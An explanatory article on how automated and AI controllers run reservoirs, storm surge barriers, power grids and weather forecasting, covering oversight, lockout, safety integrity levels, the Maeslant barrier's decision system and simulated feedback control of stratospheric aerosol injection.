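# AI controllers for weather, climate, water and power systems: oversight, lockout and the ability to intervene

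## What does it mean for AI to manage infrastructure?

Dams, waterworks, power grids and storm surge barriers depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, gates and circuit breakers. Much of this equipment runs automatically, partly because some processes need more speed and regularity than people can sustain. People use the phrase "AI managing infrastructure" for very different roles. A water company may use a model to predict tomorrow's inflow to a reservoir while an operator still makes every decision, or it may let a program open the gates without anyone making the decision.

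### The control loop

In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three ways of running a process. In manual mode, people control the process completely. In open-loop control, settings chosen beforehand determine the output, as when a gate opens at six every morning whatever the water level. In closed-loop control, the controller uses measurements of the process to adjust its commands without a person in between.

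A hypothetical reservoir has a surface area of two square kilometres and one gate in its dam. The operators want the water level to be 100 metres above sea level, a target called the set point. A river brings in 60 cubic metres of water a second and the gate lets out 40, so the level rises by 3.6 centimetres an hour.

The loop starts with a sensor, here a gauge that measures the water level. A single reading is unreliable because wind can pile water up against one shore and gauges can stick. Software therefore combines several readings to estimate the state, meaning the quantities the decision depends on. It can also estimate quantities that have no sensor. For example, if nobody measures the river, the software can work out the inflow from the release and how fast the level rises.

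Next comes the decision. A simple controller sets the release in proportion to the error:

release = 40 + 200 × (level − set point)

with the release in cubic metres a second and the levels in metres. When the water reaches 100.10 metres the formula gives 60, which equals the inflow, and the level stops rising. It also stays ten centimetres too high, so engineers usually add a term that grows for as long as the error lasts.

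An actuator, here the gate's motor, carries out the decision. Then the gauge takes a new measurement and the sequence begins again. A smaller loop inside this one often compares the gate's position with the one ordered and runs the motor until they match. NIST describes such nested loops, in which one loop supplies the set point of another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

That new measurement lets the loop correct for a gate that passes less water than its designers assumed, but the loop cannot correct for a false measurement. If the gauge sticks at 100.00, the controller keeps the release at 40 while the water rises 36 centimetres in ten hours, and the control room screen shows the reservoir exactly on target.

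### The layers of a control system

A real utility has many such loops. Engineers commonly arrange them by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the equipment at the bottom to the company's office network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies this model to AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the guidance. The table below condenses the one in the guidance and adds the reservoir.

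| Level | What it contains | At the reservoir | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, gate motor | Source of training data; finding significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, small computers beside the equipment | The device that computes the release | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
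| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' displays | The screen on which an operator watches the level and changes the set point | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives and site-wide operations software | Planning of releases and repairs | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Accounts, reports, water sales | Language models and agents for office work; threat detection across office and OT data |

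Operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and control OT from a control room. In NIST's example, the control centre collects data from its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new set points as needed. Many field devices are also programmed to act without instructions from the centre, so a gate can keep regulating the water if its link to the control room fails.

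The agencies' list includes both established and potential uses, most of which are prediction, detection or advice. CISA and its partners place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. They also expect suppliers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can modify control, and they note that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection. But the level at which a model runs is a poor guide to how much it controls. A planning model at level 3 controls every gate on the site if its results go directly to the gate controllers as set points, while an anomaly detector inside a gate controller may control nothing.

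### Types of controller

Different kinds of software can make the decision in the loop. With fixed rules, an engineer specifies what the controller does in each condition, as in the release formula above. Another engineer can read the rules and work out beforehand what the gate will do at any water level.

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to plan ahead. The software looks for the series of water releases with the lowest total cost over, say, the next 48 hours that keeps the water level and downstream flow within limits. It carries out only the first release, then measures again and recalculates the whole series. In *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, Cavraro (2024) proposes this method for systems as large as the climate, arguing that repeated measurement compensates for errors in the model.

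In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. The result is a learned controller, meaning that its behaviour, such as when it opens a reservoir gate, comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules someone wrote. Such a controller can drift, or lose accuracy, as conditions move away from its training data, for instance when silt changes how much water the reservoir holds.

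A language-model agent combines a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that lets it read data and take actions. Developers usually build some randomness into the model's output, so the same readings can lead to different commands. Such models can also produce plausible but false information, and the nine agencies advise against using them for safety decisions.

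Engineers can combine these types, for example by feeding a learned forecast of the inflow into a model predictive controller. A system's type also doesn't determine how much authority people have given it. A storm surge barrier can close on written rules without any human decision, while a language model may only draft a report for an operator to read.

### Four degrees of delegation

CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations people can review, from active AI, which directly influences control. A four-level scale shows more clearly who can stop what.

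At the lowest level of the scale, AI only forecasts. For example, a model predicts the inflow for the next two days and an operator decides how to respond. The AI issues no commands that someone might need to stop, since the operator can ignore the forecast and the gate keeps its existing controller. But if the forecast feeds directly into an automatic controller, a forecast error can move the gate before anyone reviews it, so the arrangement belongs higher on the scale.

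An advisory AI proposes a specific action, such as raising the release from a reservoir to 80 cubic metres a second at noon. An operator must approve the action before it happens, and so can block it. How useful this is depends on what else the operator knows about the reservoir, because someone who sees only the recommendation has little basis for refusing it.

An AI with more authority can change set points within limits. The model chooses a target between, say, 99.5 and 100.5 metres, and the local controller works towards it. The controller rejects any value outside that range, so the limits engineers set in advance block the worst commands even if nobody is watching. An operator can also override the model, which means giving a command that takes precedence over the automatic controller, and restore a fixed set point. If the model fails altogether, a suitably programmed local controller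 keeps using the last valid target.

The model can still cause harm while keeping the set point within its limits. Suppose the water stands at 100.5 metres and the model lowers its target from 100.5 to 99.5 metres. Both targets are allowed, but the release formula then raises the flow from 40 to 240 cubic metres a second as fast as the motor can lift the gate, which could drown people in the river bed below. The engineers need to limit how quickly the target can move as well as how far.

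When AI acts directly, its output is the command to the gate. An operator may learn of an action only after it has begun, and CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The operator can still take over by hand or switch to a simpler standby controller that has been checked. Both options require a path to the gate that does not run through the AI. Independent safety equipment can also intervene, if the owner has installed it.

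A supplier that hosts the model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it at any of these degrees. Losing the only controller that moves the gate is much worse than the inconvenience of losing a forecast.

### Loss of view, loss of control and lockout

Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the true state of the process, and loss of control means that they can no longer command it, whatever the cause. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines both terms more narrowly because its catalogue of attacks on industrial systems covers only deliberate interference. Its *Loss of View* (2020) covers a sustained or permanent loss that someone must repair on site, for instance by restarting the equipment. *Loss of Control* (2020) covers a sustained loss in which operators cannot issue any commands, even after the interference has subsided.

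MITRE lists temporary interruptions separately from sustained losses. In its *Denial of View* entry, the display recovers once the interference stops. Its *Denial of Control* entry (2020) includes a 2017 incident in Dallas, when operators could not switch off false siren alarms from the headquarters of the city's emergency office. When a process changes slowly, the difference between a temporary and a sustained loss may determine whether anyone gets hurt, but a short interruption during a flood can do as much damage as a long one in dry weather.

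Monitoring and control can fail separately. A reservoir's local controller may keep the water level steady while every screen in the control room is dark, because it needs no instructions from operators. An operator may also see on an accurate display that the water is rising, but have no working command to stop it.

Lockout is a loss of control in which the system, an attacker or a supplier keeps authorised operators out. In 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers at US water and wastewater utilities. According to MITRE, operators could no longer monitor or control equipment such as water towers and the lift stations that pump sewage to a higher level. Losing control because of a severed cable is not a lockout, and a repair crew can splice the cable. Operators facing a lockout need a way in that the system, attacker or supplier cannot block.

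### When switching off is safe

Switching off a misbehaving controller is safe only if the process it controls has a safe state, a condition it can stay in for a stated time without causing harm. Many machines have one. In an example from the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, the protection system puts a machine in its safe state by cutting power to the electric motor.

A control system failure can badly damage a blast furnace. In 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported a cyberattack on a steel mill in which parts of the control system broke down. The furnace had an uncontrolled shutdown, which MITRE says resulted in massive damage and unsafe conditions.

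The reservoir lies between these cases. If the gate freezes at a release of 40 cubic metres a second while 60 flow in, a dam with one metre to spare has about 28 hours before the water reaches the top. If a storm raises the inflow to 240 cubic metres a second, it has less than three hours. A gate that drops shut when the power fails shortens the time further, and one that swings open may flood the valley. Engineers can give the reservoir something close to a safe state by building a spillway, a fixed lip that surplus water runs over without any machinery. The spillway works only up to the flow they designed it for.

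Switching off the AI is therefore different from switching off control. NIST describes systems stepping down gradually from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more of the work, and then to manual operation. At the reservoir, this means a person or a simpler device must already be able to regulate the gate when the learned controller stops.

### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), to grade how reliably equipment brings a process to a safe state when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines the SIL as a property of a safety function, such as "open the relief gate when the water reaches 101 metres", so the grade applies to the whole chain from sensor through logic to actuator.

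A function that has to act no more than once a year is measured by the probability that it fails when needed. The failure ranges below come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial automation equipment, and the corresponding risk reduction factors come from IEC.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
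| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

IEC gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 cuts this to about once in 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less deadly. For functions that act more often or run continuously, engineers instead use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

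Whether a gate controller needs a safety integrity level (SIL) depends on what other protection exists if it fails. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a text for engineering students in Norway, treats safety functions as an addition to ordinary process control, but applies the safety standards to a control function if safety depends on its continuous operation. A learned controller that keeps the water near its target can remain ordinary process control if there is an adequate independent relief gate. On a dam with no other protection, the same controller would be performing a safety function.

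It would then need evidence of reliability that is hard to produce for any software. Software fails because of mistakes people made when they specified, wrote or changed it, rather than by wearing out as a relay does. IEC cites a British study of 34 control system incidents, in which faulty specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent and more than 60 per cent of the failures were already in the system before it entered service. A learned controller is harder still to check, because it has no written rules that an engineer can compare with the specification. Lundteigen recalls a similar dispute in the 1980s, when engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems because software was less transparent than relays and its faults could stay hidden for long periods. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. A draft third edition of its vocabulary, IEC's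 *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces definitions for artificial intelligence.

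## Which systems already act without a human decision?

The clearest case is the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. A computer system called BOS, after the Dutch for "decision and support system", decides when the barrier shuts the Nieuwe Waterweg, the 360-metre-wide channel that links Europe's largest harbour with the North Sea. BOS has the highest safety rating, SIL 4. It contains no machine learning. Engineers wrote its rules in the 1990s for Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that manages the main Dutch waterways and flood defences.

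### How the barrier closes

The barrier consists of two hollow doors, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, which normally rest in docks on either bank so that ships can pass. BOS collects weather forecasts, water gauge readings and the current state of the barrier, and uses them to simulate future water levels. CGI, which developed BOS, says the system repeats this calculation every ten minutes. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, BOS starts a closure if it predicts more than 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or more than 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. Both heights are above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to average sea level.

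BOS commands other controllers, which operate the pumps and motors, in the kind of nested loops that NIST describes. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes the division of work. On each bank, a controller named BesW runs the pumps, valves and dock gate. Another controller, BesL, drives the locomobile, the machine that pushes the door into the channel. BOS sends a command, waits for the report that the step is complete, then sends the next command.

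*Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), Rijkswaterstaat's report on storm Pia, gives the timing of the closure on 21 December 2023. BOS paged the operational team at about 01:00. Two hours later people were at their posts on both banks and at the smaller Hartel barrier nearby, which BOS also controls. The closure was already planned for 20:10. The harbour received a first warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30, and the signals for ships turned red at 18:30.

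Before the doors can move, the docks have to fill with water until the doors float, and the dock gates have to open. At 20:10, as planned, the doors moved out into the channel. Half an hour later they began to take in water and sink, and by about 21:30 both were resting on the river bed.

The barrier couldn't stay shut for long because it also holds back the Rhine. By about 02:00 the water on the river side was higher than the sea. The doors had floated up again by 04:00 and were back in their docks half an hour later, and ships could pass from about 05:00. Neither position is safe indefinitely, because the barrier lets in the storm surge when open and can eventually cause the river to flood the land behind it when closed.

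The harbour cannot stop this sequence by failing to answer. BOS sends a message to the harbour control centre before it fills the docks. In *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods to the design* (2022), Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues modelled the harbour's confirmation as a condition for filling them. Experts on BOS corrected the model, because BOS issues a warning and continues if no confirmation arrives within a time limit. This rule protects Rotterdam against a broken connection or an inattentive official.

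### The argument for removing the human decision

According to CGI, Rijkswaterstaat would accept no more than one flood in 10,000 years, so BOS could wrongly leave the barrier open no more than once in 100,000 decisions. CGI's case for automation is that a person makes a wrong decision once in 1,000, a hundred times too often. Goorden and colleagues, two of whom worked at Rijkswaterstaat, report the same limit for BOS and also apply it to failures to reopen the barrier. They add that analysis during the design showed that human decisions in critical situations undermine reliability.

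CGI calls the human error rate "scientifically proven" but names no study. A single rate is unlikely to apply to every decision. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, a standard source of such figures, gives different rates for different tasks and raises them for work under stress. Deciding whether to close a barrier, with hours of warning and colleagues present, is a different task from reading a dial during an alarm.

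The figure for BOS is a design requirement, and CGI says that no test could prove it because testing would take at least 2,000 years. The company reports a reliability above 99.995 per cent for each barrier operation. That would still allow one failure in 20,000, five times the required limit, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. The barrier has also closed too few times to show whether it meets the requirement. By the end of 2023 it had closed for three storms, and Rijkswaterstaat also closes it once a year as a test. Even if all of these roughly 28 closures had gone perfectly, a barrier that fails one time in ten would have about a one in twenty chance of the same record.

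CGI's comparison also depends on the operator's role. If its two error rates are correct and an operator must approve every closure, then in 100,000 storms BOS wrongly leaves the barrier open once and the operator wrongly refuses to close it 100 times, so the barrier stays open about 101 times. If BOS instead closes the barrier alone and the operator steps in only when BOS does nothing, both fail once in 100 million storms, assuming their errors are independent. In practice the errors are not independent, because the operator and the computer look at much the same forecasts, but this kind of backup can lower the risk that the barrier stays open and cannot raise it.

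The team at the barrier has a third job, which Zijderveld and colleagues describe as supervising the closure and intervening if BOS fails or seems about to make a wrong decision. The team could therefore also stop a correct closure by mistake. To stay within the designers' limit, it would have to do so less than once in 100,000 storms, which no human could achieve according to CGI's figure. Rijkswaterstaat either trusts its staff more than CGI's argument allows or considers an unsupervised computer a greater danger. In 2023 the team had no reason to intervene.

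Operators who take over by hand still depend on part of the control system. Beers and colleagues show the operators' commands going to BesW, so the team can work without BOS but still needs BesW. Operators can control the motors and pumps more locally only if BesW allows it.

Wrong decisions may also be a small part of the danger. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (2006), a study of the land behind the Maeslant barrier, put the chance that the whole barrier fails to close when needed at 1 in 100. If the rest of the barrier fails that often, adding a person who errs once in 1,000 raises the total from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. A 2019 letter to the Dutch lower house, Tweede Kamer (2019), announced the restart of a project to give the barrier a demonstrably reliable control system again before the 2021–22 storm season. Until then, Rijkswaterstaat could not demonstrate that the barrier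 met the legal limit on its chance of failure.

At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south, Rijkswaterstaat leaves the decision to close to people and keeps an automated emergency closing system in reserve. Dutch Water Sector, a news site, reports that staff close the barrier's 62 gates manually when they expect a surge of more than three metres, and that they had done so 27 times by January 2018.

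### Three storm closures

BOS carried out the procedure in each of the three storm closures up to the end of 2023. For the first two, people had lowered the level at which it would act.

| | November 2007 | January 2018 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing level at Rotterdam | Temporarily lowered | Lowered from 3.00 to 2.60 m for one closure | 3.00 m, the normal level |
| Doors began to move out | 23:06 on 8 November | 14:41 on 3 January | 20:10 on 21 December |
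| Highest water on the sea side, at Hoek van Holland | 3.16 m | 2.50 m | 3.13 m |

According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag van de stormvloed van 9 november 2007 (SR88)* (2007), the manager of the Maeslant barrier lowered its closing level while the forecast for Hoek van Holland, at the mouth of the channel, stood at 2.90 metres. The barrier reopened fully at 21:35 the next evening, more than 22 hours after the doors had begun to move. It had pushed up the water in front of it, so the sea at Hoek van Holland rose a few decimetres higher than forecast. *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), an article in the Dutch water magazine H2O, reports that a computer carried out the closure with almost 20 people on duty. One team monitored the water, another monitored the machinery, and a third was there to make decisions. A technician told the magazine that they could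 switch to manual control if necessary.

For one storm in January 2018, Rijkswaterstaat lowered the barrier's closure threshold for Rotterdam to force it to close (Kroos, 2018, *Stormvloedrapport 3 en 4 januari 2018 (SR96)*). Dutch Water Sector explains that this allowed a test under storm conditions. The forecast for Rotterdam that morning was 2.72 metres, and under the normal rule the barrier would have stayed open. Kroos also records that BOS decided to close the barrier later than planned. The water at Rotterdam peaked at 2.45 metres.

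The December 2023 closure was the first automatic one at the normal level since the barrier was completed, and the only one of the three in which nobody had adjusted the rule beforehand. The water at Rotterdam was forecast to reach 3.00 metres with the barrier open, and it reached 2.44 metres with the barrier closed. In the other two cases, the manager determined whether the barrier would close that day by changing one number, and left the timing and execution to BOS. These cases show that people can keep a good deal of influence over an automatic system without approving its individual actions.

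### What the engineers checked, and what they left out

According to CGI, BOS has more than 400,000 lines of code. Its developers used formal methods, which describe software in mathematical notation so that engineers can prove statements about it instead of only testing examples. They described the data and functions in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. They used another language, Promela, to model the order in which the functions run. A program called Spin can search Promela models for errors. According to Goorden and colleagues, the developers verified three subsystems with Spin: one that monitors and controls the other subsystems, one that obtains measurements, and one that commands the controllers at the barrier.

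The BOS script, the module that holds the rules for when and how to close the barrier, was not formalised. Those rules existed only as ordinary text.

Even where a formal specification existed, programmers wrote the C++ code from it by hand, so a correct specification didn't guarantee correct code. According to Beers and colleagues, Madlener and others later compared the specification and code for the component that determines whether the water will rise too high, and found discrepancies. It is also uncertain how much the formal methods improved BOS. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, who took part in the project, didn't try to measure the effect in their 1999 paper on its lessons.

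By 2022, few people in industry could still read Z and Promela, and Goorden and colleagues doubted that a software company could reuse the old specifications to renovate or replace BOS. The text of the closing rules was also hard to use, because it listed the steps of a closure in order without the conditions that made the order necessary. The researchers had to question the remaining experts to recover those conditions, and in doing so learned that the harbour's confirmation was optional.

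They then applied a different method, supervisory control synthesis, to part of the BOS script. Engineers describe what the equipment can do and what it must never do, and an algorithm works out a supervisor that blocks every forbidden command. One requirement, for example, allows the dock gate to open only when the water in the dock has risen fully. The supervisor must not depend on preventing events it can't control, such as a sensor switching on. It must always leave a way to finish the procedure, and it may not forbid more than the requirements make necessary. Given 19 component models and 95 requirements, the algorithm took a few seconds to produce a supervisor for about eight million possible states. This was a proof of concept, and Rijkswaterstaat has not put the supervisor in charge of the barrier.

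Beers and colleagues modelled BesW, whose design document contains 15,000 lines of low-level control code. They translated its behaviour, including the manual and test modes, into about 5,000 lines of a specification language. The model has about 500 trillion possible states. They checked 40 properties, such as the rule that the process of opening a dock gate finishes if and only if at least two switches indicate that the gate is open. Of these, 36 held as first written, and three held after the researchers reworded them. Experts had deliberately made one of those three false to test whether the method could detect the error. The last property failed because it described a function from an older specification that was no longer in use.

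The work also exposed a flaw in the design document. The controller could switch on more pumps than the power supply allows when some pumps break down. The document was Rijkswaterstaat's authoritative description of the software, and nobody had formally checked it before.

The researchers limited the verification to certain water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves. They also assumed that BOS sends its commands in a sensible order, and omitted both the protocol between BOS and BesW and the notifications to human operators. The model would therefore not detect a failure to alert an operator during a real storm. Rijkswaterstaat keeps the model secret for national security, so outsiders cannot repeat the check. It plans to replace the control software and wants complete formal descriptions for the new version.

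### Learned controllers in industry

Some learned controllers also act without a human decision, mainly in industrial plants. For 35 days in early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning program run part of a distillation process, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The program adjusted the valves itself to keep the liquid at the right level and the product up to standard while using as much waste heat as possible. Experienced operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional automatic controllers could not handle the process.

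Yokogawa trained the program on a simulator of the plant before connecting it to the real valves. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently in March 2023 after about a year of use. By the companies' own figures, it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. They had no conventional controller to compare it with because none had managed the task.

This is a full deployment, and the program acts directly, which is the highest of the four degrees of delegation. But it controls only a small part of one plant. If it performs badly, operators can set the valves by hand again, provided they have kept the skill, or stop the process and lose some production. Google had given a learned controller direct command of data-centre cooling in 2018, and people could take back control of that process too. In November 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several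 learned controllers were working together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they help remove acidic gases from natural gas.

### Reservoirs and stormwater

Water systems use a lot of automation, most of which follows written rules. South Bend, Indiana, has had sensors and automatic valves in its sewers since about 2008. During a storm, software directs water towards pipes that still have room, using a kind of market in which parts of the network bid for capacity. Some stormwater ponds in the United States open a valve before forecast rain to make space. Nobody approves each valve movement, but engineers wrote the bidding rules and the conditions under which the pond valves open.

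Learned versions of these controllers exist mainly in simulation. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems*, Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a program to operate the valves of a simulated network of ponds. It learned to control water levels and flows, but its performance depended heavily on how the researchers set up the learning problem, and training took a lot of computing. This sensitivity is a serious problem for a city because it has no second sewer network for testing other versions.

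In *Tree-based reinforcement learning for optimal water reservoir operation*, Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues (2010) used data from Lake Como in Italy to work out water-release rules that balanced preventing floods around the lake against supplying farmers downstream. They tested the rules in simulation, and the lake's managers kept control of the gates.

The US Army Corps of Engineers now uses forecasts of heavy rain to operate the dam at Lake Mendocino in California. It can keep more water behind the dam when no large storm is forecast and release it when one is. Corps staff make that decision, and the forecasts are only advisory.

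### Power grids

Power grids could not work if people had to approve every action. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT runs an optimisation program about every five minutes and sends the results to generators as set points. Control room staff can intervene, but they don't review each set point before it goes out. All of these systems use fixed thresholds and equations written by engineers, and none relies on a learned controller.

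Learned models influence grid operation through forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, which operators use widely. Where such a forecast feeds directly into the dispatch program, an error can change the output of power stations within minutes.

Battery controllers act more independently. Tesla's Autobidder software uses forecasts and optimisation to control when the Hornsdale battery in South Australia buys, stores and sells electricity. The battery's capacity and the electricity market's rules limit what the software can do.

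Using learned programs to control the network itself is still at the research stage. RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, has organised competitions in which programs run a simulated grid and reroute power when lines overload. In 2021 RTE added a requirement that the programs alert a human operator when they predicted difficulty. RTE is aiming for an assistant in the control room. In 2025 the California grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages. The software has no access to the grid's switches in this role.

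### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has gone furthest in adopting learned models, although these models do not control anything. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025. In July it added a second version, which produces many forecasts from slightly different starting points to show how uncertain the outlook is. AIFS learned from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and it makes longer forecasts by repeating that step. It runs alongside ECMWF's physics-based system, which still supplies its starting conditions.

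The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own global machine-learning weather models in December 2025. One combines machine-learning and physics-based forecasts. NOAA acknowledged that its first version was weaker at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones, which is one reason to keep the older models running.

These systems are fully deployed, but at the lowest degree of delegation. However, some forecasts go to programs that can close a harbour, such as BOS at the Maeslant barrier. During storm Pia, Dutch forecasters relied on physics-based weather models, and Zijderveld and colleagues found that the forecast water levels ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high. Errors of that size can determine whether a forecast crosses the level at which a barrier closes. If a learned model supplied the weather data for BOS, it would help determine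 when the barrier closes, even if the rules in BOS stayed the same.

### Written rules and neural networks

The Maeslant barrier shows that a public authority can let software make a decision on which a city's safety depends. It is weaker evidence for giving a neural network the same authority, because trust in the barrier's software, BOS, comes mostly from engineers being able to read its rules line by line. They did this less thoroughly than the SIL 4 rating might suggest, but researchers who returned to the rules after 25 years could still find out what each one was for.

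A neural network has thousands or millions of numbers instead of such lines, and no single number encodes the rule that a dock gate must stay shut until the dock is full. Some mathematical checks are possible. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to prevent aircraft collisions. But someone must first write down the property to check, and at the barrier even the experts' own documents left out the reasons for many steps.

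Neural networks are also harder to correct. When Goorden and colleagues learned that BOS may continue without the harbour's confirmation, they added one alternative to one condition and could see exactly what they had changed. Engineers would normally correct a similar mistake in a neural network by retraining it, which can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the harbour, so they would have to repeat all their tests.

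## Could the weather or the climate be put under automatic control?

No AI system controls the weather or the climate today. Learned models forecast the weather, and several countries seed clouds to get more rain or snow, but controllers for typhoons or the planet's temperature exist only in simulations and proposals. The two control problems differ because the Earth's average temperature responds slowly and fairly predictably to a change in its energy balance, while a disturbance too small to measure can change a storm's course.

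### Holding the global temperature

Most work on climate control concerns stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do naturally. The simplest model of it treats the Earth as one box with a single temperature. Greenhouse gases heat the box by a certain number of watts per square metre (W/m²), called the forcing. As the box warms it loses more heat to space, here 1.2 W/m² for each degree:

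heat capacity × rate of warming = forcing − 1.2 × warming − aerosol cooling

With a forcing of 3 W/m² and no aerosols, the warming stops at 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 °C. If a proportional controller adds 3 W/m² of aerosol cooling for every degree of warming, the warming stops at 3 / (1.2 + 3) = 0.71 °C. It can't reach zero, because at zero the controller would add no aerosols. The reservoir gate that held the water ten centimetres too high had the same defect, and the remedy is the same. An integral term keeps increasing the cooling while any warming remains, so the box settles only when the warming is gone and the aerosols offset the full 3 W/m².

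The integral term needs careful tuning. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (Soldatenko and Yusupov, 2017) uses a similar one-box model with the heat capacity of the atmosphere and the top 75 metres of the ocean. With that heat capacity, the box above gets most of the way to its final temperature in about six years without control, and in about two years with the proportional controller. If the integral term grows faster than about 0.6 W/m² per degree per year, the box cools below the target before it settles.

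Greenhouse gas forcing also keeps rising, by 0.07 W/m² a year in the highest of the four scenarios that Soldatenko and Yusupov use. At that rate, a controller with an integral term of 0.5 would leave the temperature a constant 0.14 °C above its target. Designers can reduce that error with feedforward, injecting the amount they expect to need in advance and using feedback only to correct the remainder.

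Raising the proportional gain tenfold would also shrink the error, to about 0.1 °C. But if a natural fluctuation then made one year 0.2 °C warmer, the controller would respond with 6 W/m² of extra cooling, twice the forcing it was built to offset, and the particles would stay in the atmosphere after the fluctuation had passed.

### Three temperatures and four injection sites

A controller that tracks only the global average temperature could meet its target while cooling some regions too much and others too little. If it injected all the particles in the north, the northern hemisphere would cool more than the southern one and tropical rain belts would shift south. The controllers in the main SAI simulations therefore try to hold three measures at their targets. Cavraro defines T0 as the global mean temperature, T1 as a measure of the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and T2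 as a measure of the difference between the equator and the poles. The software calculates each one by multiplying the temperature at every latitude by a weight and averaging the results. The weight is 1 for T0, sin(latitude) for T1, and (3 × sin²(latitude) − 1) / 2 for T2.

The aerosol layer has three matching patterns: one uniform, one stronger in one hemisphere, and one that varies between the equator and the poles. Injections at four latitudes, 15° and 30° north and south, about five kilometres above the base of the stratosphere, can approximate combinations of the three. A proportional-integral controller compares the measured temperatures with their targets, calculates how much of each pattern is needed, and converts those amounts into four injection rates.

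Kravitz, MacMartin, Tilmes and colleagues (2017) tested this in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives*. In a full climate model with high greenhouse gas emissions, the controller adjusted the four rates once a year from 2020 to 2099. It kept all three measures near their 2020 levels. In the last year it injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, roughly three times what Mount Pinatubo emitted in 1991. Summers came out too cool and winters too warm because the targets were annual averages. Rainfall, for which the controller had no target, fell below its 2020 level.

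This controller follows fixed rules and was not trained on data, but predicting how the climate will respond to its commands still requires a climate model.

Injections can also be planned in advance instead of adjusted by feedback. Soldatenko and Yusupov calculate all the injections from 2020 to 2100 to find the plan that uses the least aerosol effort and returns the temperature in 2100 to its 2020 level. Under the highest scenario, which otherwise brings 3.8 °C of warming in their model, the plan leaves most of the injection until late and needs 42.5 million tonnes of aerosol in the stratosphere in 2100. The planet overheats in the meantime, because their objective puts no limit on the temperature before the final year. Nobody corrects the plan with measurements along the way, so it would continue unchanged after a volcanic eruption.

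### Why a region may not show the effect

Even a controller that held the global mean exactly would be hard to judge from any one country, because regional temperature and rainfall vary a great deal from year to year without any intervention. Averaging over the whole globe cancels much of that variation.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose SAI cools both the globe and one region by 0.3 °C, and that observers compare the average of a number of years before the start with the average of the same number of years after it. They accept the cooling as real if it is twice the standard error of the difference. The number of years they need on each side is

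years = 8 × (year-to-year variation / cooling)²

If the global mean typically varies by 0.1 °C from one year to the next, one year on each side is enough. If the region varies by 0.6 °C, it takes 32 years on each side. The true figure would be higher, because warm years tend to cluster and greenhouse warming continues. Rainfall varies more than temperature, so its trends are even harder to detect.

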